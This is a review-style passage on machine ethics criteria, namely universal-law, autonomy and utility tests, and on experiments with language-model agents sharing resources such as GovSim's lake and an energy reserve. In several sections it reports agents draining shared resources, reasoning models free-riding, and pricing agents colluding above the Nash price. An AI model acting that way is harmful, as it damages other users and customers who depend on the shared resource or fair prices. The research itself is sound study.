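In a driving example by Kim and colleagues, a pedestrian runs in front of a car while another car follows closely behind. Not braking would certainly kill or seriously injure the pedestrian, so it violates the pedestrian's autonomy. Braking passes the autonomy test even if a rear collision is likely, because the car behind may still stop in time. Since braking is the only option left, Kim and colleagues do not apply the other tests.

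Under this reasoning, a likely crash and a certain one lead to very different results. If the car behind were certain to crash and injure its driver, braking would fail the autonomy test too, so every option would be unethical. The utility test couldn't help the driver choose, because E(A′) would be false for every action, which would make the formula true and let every option pass.

Kim and colleagues do not say what a machine should do when every option fails a test. This is awkward because Hooker and Kim criticise a rival system, which relies on the intuitions of professional ethicists, for giving no guidance when the ethicists disagree. Their point that a machine may have to choose, and that "not making a choice is itself a choice", also applies when every option fails.

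A designer could add a fallback. On a server, rejecting a request until somebody reviews it is often safe enough. A moving car needs a different fallback, such as Wright's suggestion of minimising violations of rights. Choosing the option with the highest utility would also settle the choice, but it would remove the protection of autonomy when a violation is unavoidable. Any fallback needs its own justification, because the three tests do not provide one.

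Passing all three tests doesn't prove that an action is right either. Kim and colleagues accept that the conditions may not be sufficient, even together. McDonald gives the example of a car whose buyer agrees that its doors will stay locked unless the driver is about to do whatever benefits the most people. Everyone could sign such a contract, the buyer has consented, and the arrangement maximises utility, yet it seems wrong to hold people to it. McDonald also finds the utility test too demanding, because someone who tells a car to drive to the shop for brie doesn't want to hear that another trip would do more good.

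### Rules, welfare and universal law in layers

Several proposals assign the criteria to different stages of a decision. Richard Hare, in *Moral Thinking* (1981), recommended that people follow simple rules in everyday life and use utilitarian reasoning to choose those rules and to resolve conflicts between them. Kim and colleagues report that Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz proposed using written ethical rules to constrain what a machine learns from observation. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022), in *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, reviewed 60 papers on ethical principles in computing and recommended combining several principles, because the people who share a system often have different values. They call a design hybrid if it combines rules imposed from above with observation of the context.

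Kim and colleagues' design can include all three families of criteria. The machine runs on if–then rules. The generalization and autonomy tests check those rules, and a welfare calculation chooses among the options that pass. A designer can run the slow tests in advance, so the machine keeps most of the speed and predictability of a fixed rule system. Kim and colleagues say it would be fairly straightforward to generate the test propositions automatically, though less so for utility.

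A generalization test is useful for finding rules that work only while few agents use them. Kim and colleagues suggest that drivers might ignore sirens if all ambulances used them on every trip. Similarly, if agents sharing a server mark every job as urgent to get it served sooner, the label no longer speeds up any of the jobs.

The test is much less useful for choosing between rules that apply equally to everyone. Suppose again that agent 1 values its yield twice as much as the others value theirs, and that a welfare calculation maximises the sum of payoffs under whatever rule the operator sets.

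| Rule for each agent | Draws | Payoffs | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 6, 0, 0 | 72, 0, 0 | 72 |
| At most 4 units | 4, 0, 0 | 64, 0, 0 | 64 |
| At most 2 units | 2, 1.5, 1.5 | 28, 10.5, 10.5 | 49 |
| At least 1 unit | 4.5, 1, 1 | 49.5, 5.5, 5.5 | 60.5 |
| At least 1.76 units | 3.36, 1.76, 1.76 | 34.5, 9, 9 | 52.5 |

All five rules treat the agents alike, and all five sets of draws fit within the pool. But an upper limit of 4 does not protect agents 2 and 3, because the welfare calculation still assigns them nothing. A guaranteed minimum does protect them. With about 1.76 units, each gets the 9 it would have had at the uncontrolled equilibrium, while agent 1 gets 34.5 instead of 18. The guarantee reduces the sum from 72 to 52.5. In Sloev and Lianos's result about lower bounds, whoever sets the bounds similarly chooses the division.

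The order of the layers also matters. If the minimum always takes priority, the operator must honour it even when agent 1 urgently needs the whole pool, but if the welfare calculation can override it, agents 2 and 3 are not guaranteed their minimum. Sen's theorem rules out a general method that always respects both personal spheres and unanimous preferences, so a designer who wants both has to decide which to prioritise when they conflict.

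The facts behind a rule can also change after the designer has tested it. If drivers in a city become used to self-driving cars that wait for a gap, they may stop making room for cars that enter without waiting. A rule that allows this could then become dangerous. A layered system therefore needs someone to repeat the tests as conditions change and to decide which rule applies in the meantime.

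## Experiments with artificial agents and people

### Universal-law reasoning in people

Psychologists have tested whether people apply a universal-law test without being asked to. In *The Logic of Universalization Guides Moral Judgment* (2020), Sydney Levine and colleagues gave people stories about harms that occur only if enough people act. In one story, a new hook makes fishing easier. The fish will survive if a few people use it but disappear if many do. In every version of the story, only one person is going to use the hook, so the fish are safe, but the versions differ in how many other people would like to use it.

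Participants judged one person's use of the hook less acceptable when many others also wanted to use it. Expected harm cannot explain this difference, because it was the same in every version. Nor can a fixed rule against the hook, which would forbid using it however many people wanted to. Levine and colleagues concluded that people ask what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same. They found similar patterns in children.

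This question compares outcomes for the group, whereas the maxim test checks whether the agent's own purpose would fail. Unlike the maxim test, it also counts only those who would want to act. An agent that runs its jobs at 3 a.m. therefore passes if nobody else wants that hour, without having to redescribe its maxim first. However, the agent has to know how many others are interested, and on a shared server it often doesn't.

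Boris van Leeuwen and Ingela Alger (2024) estimated people's moral preferences from choices with money at stake rather than from judgments about stories. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) uses their results as a benchmark. Van Leeuwen and Alger's 112 participants played three short games. In one, the sequential prisoner's dilemma, the first player decides whether to cooperate, and the second sees that decision before making their own. Both earn more if both cooperate than if neither does, but a player earns most by defecting against a partner who cooperates. Participants cooperated as first movers 30% of the time.

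Van Leeuwen and Alger fitted a model that includes the Kantian weight of *homo moralis*, along with a dislike of earning less or more than the other player. They estimated the Kantian weight at 0.10. In the pool example, that weight alone would reduce each agent's draw only from 3 to about 2.86 and raise its yield from 9 to about 9.8. Universalization may therefore affect people's judgments of others more than their own actions, although the stories and the games differ too much for a direct comparison.

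### Language models at a shared lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), a simulation for studying how language models manage a shared resource. Five copies of a model play fishers at a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, then see what everyone caught and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses. Otherwise the run ends after 12 months.

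When the lake is full, the agents can catch 50 tons a month between them, or 10 each, without reducing the stock. Each agent has instructions to maximise its own long-term income but none to cooperate. Two other versions of the simulation have the same mathematics but different stories, one about shepherds on a pasture and one about factories polluting a river.

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each version. The best performer, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all 12 months in 8 of its 15 runs, while many of the smaller models exhausted it in the first month. Without conversation, the four models that had survived more than 10% of the time overused the resource by 22% more. When asked to choose a catch in isolation, even the best model chose a sustainable one at most 30% of the time.

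These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the figures are now mainly of historical interest. The experiment most relevant to universal-law tests changed the prompt.

### What the universalization prompt added

Piatti and colleagues added one sentence to each agent's memory: "if everyone fishes more than F tons, the lake population will shrink next month." The program replaced F with the current sustainable catch per agent, which is 10 when the lake is full. In cases where the models had not already survived the full year, the average survival time rose by 4 months. The average harvest rose by 29 units per agent. Efficiency, the harvest as a share of the 120 units an agent can sustainably take in a year, rose by 24 percentage points.

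*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery experiment with some of the same models and several newer ones, using three runs for each. The table shows results from both studies. The figure before the arrow is for the original prompt, and the figure after it is for the prompt with the extra sentence.

| Model | Study | Months survived | Tons caught per agent |
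|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Piatti and colleagues | 1 → 1 | 20 → 20 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Piatti and colleagues | 1 → 12 | 20 → 109 |
| GPT-4o | Piatti and colleagues | 12 → 12 | 71 → 117 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Curvo and colleagues | 1 → 12 | 20 → 120 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Curvo and colleagues | 12 → 12 | 119 → 120 |

The sentence helped a great deal in some cases, but it both directs the agent's attention to what would happen if everyone overfished and gives the exact threshold for overfishing, F. An agent that ignored the first part could still use F as a limit, so the experiment cannot distinguish a universal-law test from a fixed rule of "at most 10 tons".

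GPT-4o's results suggest that the number matters. Without the extra sentence, GPT-4o agents already survived the full year in the fishery, but they were too cautious, catching only about 6 tons each per month. With the sentence, they caught nearly 10. Imagining that everyone overfishes gives an agent a reason to take less, so it cannot explain why these agents took more. Most likely, they did so because the sentence indicated that 10 tons was safe.

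In a separate test, Piatti and colleagues checked whether models could calculate the threshold for themselves. Differences in accuracy on this test accounted for about 80% of the variation in how long the models survived. The weaker models may therefore have been unable to work out what a sensible criterion required, and the prompt gave them the answer.

Two later studies varied the prompt to separate the effects. Silverio and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, confirmed that the original sentence improves performance but attributed most of the improvement to its numerical instructions rather than to universalization. Across a wider set of prompts, those with explicit numbers consistently outperformed abstract ethical ones. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* tested universalization prompts at several levels of abstraction, along with prompts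 based on Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which one chooses without knowing one's own position. Explicit limits helped older models most, while newer models coped better with implied limits.

Newer models might therefore be able to apply an abstract universal-law test without being given a number. GovSim's fishery is a poor way to check this, though, because DeepSeek-V3, for example, caught over 99% of the possible total without the extra sentence, which left almost no room for improvement.

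### Learning the best common action

Agents can also learn a criterion through training instead of reading it in a prompt. *Kant-Q* (2026) presents a learning algorithm for simple Kantian equilibrium, the action that each agent would most like all of them to take. The algorithm treats the catch as one decision for the whole group, so when an agent tries a larger catch, everyone catches more and the result shows the full effect on the lake.

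In GovSim's fishery, with eight possible catch sizes, the trained agents caught 10 tons each from a full lake, never overused it and ended the year with 120 tons each. The results were the same with 200 agents and a lake 40 times as large. The agents' policy also matched the exact solution that the researchers calculated by another method.

The comparison algorithm, team IQL, had the agents learn separately. Five agents trained this way also sustained the lake's fish stock for 12 months and caught 113 tons each on average. But they divided the fish unequally and overused the lake in 16% of their monthly decisions. They scored 0.70 on an equality scale from 0 to 1, whereas the Kantian agents scored 1.

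The Kantian agents' perfect equality should not count as a finding, because the algorithm learns only one catch for everybody. Unlike the prompting experiments, this one leaves no doubt about which criterion the agents follow. It also shows that they can find the sustainable catch without being told it. The algorithm applies only to symmetric games, so it does not address what "the same action" means for agents with different boats or needs.

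### Agents that drained an energy reserve

The agents in *Draining the Energy Commons* had no criterion for permissible action. Four copies of a language model acted as households that produce electricity by day and need it at night. Each had to maintain its own supply. The prompt included a note that heavy use of the shared reserve could reduce its future capacity for everyone, but no instruction to preserve the reserve or to cooperate. The agents could not communicate or see what the others had taken.

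Each household needed 2.75 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night beyond its own supply, or 11 kWh in total. The reserve could hold 60 kWh and started half full, the level at which it replenished fastest. The researchers varied only the rate of replenishment, with a maximum of 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh per round. In the last two conditions, the agents could not draw the full 11 kWh every night without running the reserve down.

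The table shows the average shortfall below the half-full level over 24 rounds. A value of 0 means the reserve never ended a night below half, and a value of 1 would mean it was always empty.

| Fastest replenishment (kWh per round) | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 9.17 | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

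Each figure is the average of ten runs. In the scarcest condition, 29 of the 30 runs ended a night with an almost empty reserve. As a result, the agents bought at least 93% of their emergency power from the grid in the second half of the run.

The four households would have needed very little restraint to keep the reserve half full, even in the scarcest condition. Their combined draw had to fall from 11 to 9.17 kWh. Ignoring wear on the reserve, that is about 0.46 kWh each, less than 5% of a household's nightly demand of 10 kWh.

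The study compares the runs with two calculated benchmarks. In the first, a planner chooses one policy for all four households to give the group as much service as possible over time. Because the households are identical, this policy satisfies both the sum criterion and simple Kantian equilibrium. In the second, each household seeks as much service as possible for itself, taking the others' policies as given. When service in each round counts 5% less than in the round before, the reserve stays at or above half in both benchmarks. When it counts 10% less, the selfish households drain the reserve roughly as badly as the language models did.

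In the one-round pool example, selfish agents overuse the resource because each gains by doing so. The energy agents did badly even by their own standard, because they depended on the reserve later. Better foresight might have solved this problem without any moral criterion. But greater reasoning effort had mixed effects. In the scarcest condition, it reduced Gemini's shortfall from 0.455 to 0.102 but did not significantly change the other two models' shortfalls.

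The benchmarks cover only policies that contribute, save and request constant fractions, and the selfish benchmark is only an approximate equilibrium. The experiment used a single prompt and tested no remedy, so it identifies a problem that a permission criterion might solve but does not show that one would.

### Kantian prompts and better reasoning

Samoylenko uses a tragedy-of-the-commons game, based on agents that share limited computing resources, to test whether adding Kantian agents improves strategies and payoffs. The Kantian agents are told to consider what would happen if the other relevant agents followed the same rule. The rest are told to maximise their own payoff.

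Samoylenko concludes that language models can, with several qualifications, reproduce Kantian reasoning, and that doing so may be useful in practice. The results depend on how the prompt specifies the Kantian agent, so an operator would have to test the exact wording. This dependence is to be expected if "the same rule" has several meanings, as in the dispute over Roemer's theory.

Weaker models sometimes appeared more effective than stronger ones. One possible but speculative reason is that stronger models are better at identifying when they could gain by departing from the Kantian instruction. Some evidence from other games fits this explanation. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, tended to free-ride in public goods games. In these games, agents contribute to a common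 fund and can spend their own resources to reward cooperation or punish free riders. Lu and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, two small reasoning models, almost never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma.

Yet in GovSim, van Erven and colleagues found that models trained for reasoning did better than general-purpose models of similar size. The difference probably comes from the games. In GovSim, an agent that empties the lake loses its own future income, so a better reasoner has a selfish reason to limit its catch. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, and better reasoning makes this easier to see. Greater capability may therefore solve problems of foresight but not conflicts of interest, where a permission criterion matters most.

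### Fine-tuning GPT-4o on two kinds of preference

Lu and colleagues first tested GPT-4o on the same games that van Leeuwen and Alger had used with people, and found that it cooperated far more often. In the prisoner's dilemma, it cooperated 97% of the time as first mover, compared with 30% for people. As second mover, it returned cooperation 98% of the time, compared with 31% for people. It almost never cooperated with a partner that had defected.

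GPT-4o's estimated Kantian weight was only about 0.05, half the figure for people, although it cooperated almost every time and so looked like an agent with strong moral principles. In the fitted model, a strong dislike of earning more than the other player accounted for most of its behaviour. People became more willing to cooperate as cooperation became more rewarding, but changing the payoffs made little difference to GPT-4o. Lu and colleagues suggest that it may be following a rule to cooperate whenever possible. They warn that the estimates summarise behaviour and do not reveal what happens inside GPT-4o.

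Prompting GPT-4o to be purely self-interested, or to balance self-interest with Kantian concerns, changed its average behaviour but did not make it reliable enough for the researchers' purposes. They therefore fine-tuned it (trained it further on selected examples). They calculated the best choices in the games for two kinds of agent, the self-interested *homo economicus* and the partly Kantian *homo moralis*, and trained one version of GPT-4o on each agent's reasoning and choices. In the games, both versions followed their intended preferences more consistently than the original model did.

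In a more demanding test, Lu and colleagues examined whether the preferences carry over to tasks outside the training data. They used dilemmas about self-driving cars based on the Moral Machine experiment. Both versions preferred cars that save the larger number of people. The self-interested version became less willing to buy such a car when members of its imagined family would be passengers, while the Kantian version gave the same answer whoever was in the car. These results match what the two theories predict, although the agents were only answering questions.

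The agents also set prices as two competing sellers. Under a prompt that implicitly encouraged collusion, all three versions charged more than the Nash equilibrium price. The original GPT-4o came close to the monopoly price, and the Kantian version charged the least. Under a prompt that emphasised competition, the self-interested version charged the Nash price and the Kantian version charged considerably less.

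Lu and colleagues see the Kantian version as a possible safeguard against collusion between pricing algorithms. But if *homo moralis* considers only the sellers' profits, it should raise prices, as collusion does. Each seller gains when the other raises its price, so a seller that gives any weight to the profit it would make if both charged the same price has a reason to charge more than the Nash price.

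The same thing happens in the pool if each unit is a product for sale and its worth, 12 − X, is the market price. Three self-interested sellers offer 9 units at a price of 3, while three fully Kantian sellers offer 6 units at a price of 6, just as a cartel would. A universal-law test that includes only the agents can therefore harm everyone else, in this case the customers.

A designer therefore could not have predicted the Kantian version's low prices from the formula used to train it. It may have learned something broader from the examples, such as a tendency to treat others well, and applied that to the customers. The experiment gives good evidence that fine-tuning on a few games can change behaviour in quite different tasks, but weaker evidence that the change corresponds to a particular moral theory.

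### Mechanisms and contracts

The experiments so far try to change how agents choose. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* that this is not enough, because even individually well-aligned agents can cause collective harm when they share finite resources. They say researchers should study such agents together with the institutions that govern them.

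Raphael Köster and colleagues used machine learning to design such an institution in an experiment with people, reported in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem* (2025). Groups played a game in which an allocation mechanism distributed resources from a common pool, and each player decided how much to keep and how much to return. Returned resources grew, so the pool lasted only if players returned enough.

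The researchers trained neural networks to imitate human players. They then trained a mechanism on these simulated players to maximise the players' total return, and tested it with real people. It produced a larger surplus than two simpler mechanisms, one that gave resources to players unconditionally and another that made each player's allocation depend on what that player had returned.

The learned mechanism gave players more when the pool was well stocked, and temporarily gave less to those who returned too little. This resembles the graduated sanctions that Ostrom found in lasting commons, where offenders lose something but can soon regain full access. The players also ended up with roughly equal gains, even though the mechanism was trained to maximise the sum. In the pool example, maximising the sum can leave two of the agents with nothing, but in this game excluding players would have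 lowered the total because the pool depended on their returns. Equality might not help produce a high total in a different game.

Köster and colleagues then examined the learned policy and wrote a simpler mechanism that people could understand. It performed about as well, and players liked it better. A rule utilitarian would approve of using total welfare to design simple rules in this way.

*CoopEval* (2026) compares four ways of sustaining cooperation among language models: repeating the game, giving agents reputations, letting them delegate decisions to a mediator, and letting them sign contracts that set payments between them based on the outcome. Across four social dilemmas, contracts and mediation worked best among capable models. Repetition worked much less well when agents changed partners between rounds.

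The success of contracts fits Gibbard's idea that agents can escape an inefficient outcome by trading their rights. It also suggests a way to deal with stronger reasoners, since a model that is good at pursuing its own interest has a reason to cooperate if a contract makes defection unprofitable. *CoopEval* found that the mechanisms became even more effective under evolutionary pressure to maximise individual payoffs. Contracts can still divide the gains very unequally, as in the pool.

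### From simulations to deployed agents

In most of these simulations, every agent is a copy of the same model with the same role, whereas agents on a real server may come from different companies and have different aims. Two experiments with GovSim give some idea of how much such differences matter.

Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents establish a norm for three months and then added a newcomer with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53% to 33%, and the average harvest per agent fell from 66 to 35 units. In some runs the others persuaded the newcomer to take less. The simulation, GovSim, gave agents no direct power to restrict one another's catch, and only about 1% of messages across the models tested fell into a category that included punishment.

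Curvo and colleagues mixed models of different ability. GPT-4o-mini typically took 20 tons in the first month, twice its share. When one GPT-4o-mini agent joined four DeepSeek-V3 agents, it reduced its catch after they explained the problem, and the fish stock lasted 12 months in all three runs. In one conversation, it agreed to a limit of 10 tons if everyone else did the same. Similar conditional policies protect compliant agents from exploitation. The DeepSeek agents also took less than their share when necessary to prevent a collapse, much as an act utilitarian would.

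With two GPT-4o-mini agents and three DeepSeek-V3 agents, only one run in three lasted the year. Groups made up only of GPT-4-turbo agents always lasted 12 months, but groups of four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted an average of 3.7 months. An operator who tests a model only with copies of itself could therefore badly overestimate how well it will manage a resource shared with other models.

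Agents may also differ in power. Borah (2026) points out in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* that in many real fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, some people or institutions have far more control than others over what everyone extracts. A model that shares fairly among equals might behave differently when it or another agent controls the supply.

The story around the game also affects how long agents survive. GovSim's three versions have the same mathematics, but GPT-4-turbo survived the full year in every run of the fishery and lasted only 2 months on the pasture. Claude 3 Opus did better on the pasture, surviving in 80% of runs compared with 60% in the fishery, but it never lasted beyond the first month by the river. Curvo and colleagues added a version in which housemates must remove rubbish before it makes their house unlivable. GPT-4o-mini, which had emptied the lake in one month,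 kept the house livable for 12 months. Agents in this version also discussed taking turns, as the fishers of Alanya do with their fishing sites.

If a model applied a criterion reliably, changing the story should not affect the result so much. A model's success at sharing a simulated lake is therefore weak evidence that it will share an API budget well. A more informative test would use the actual resource and mixture of agents, with real limits on what each agent can see. Even then, a successful trial would show only how those agents behave under those conditions, so a new model or a changed prompt would be a reason to repeat it.
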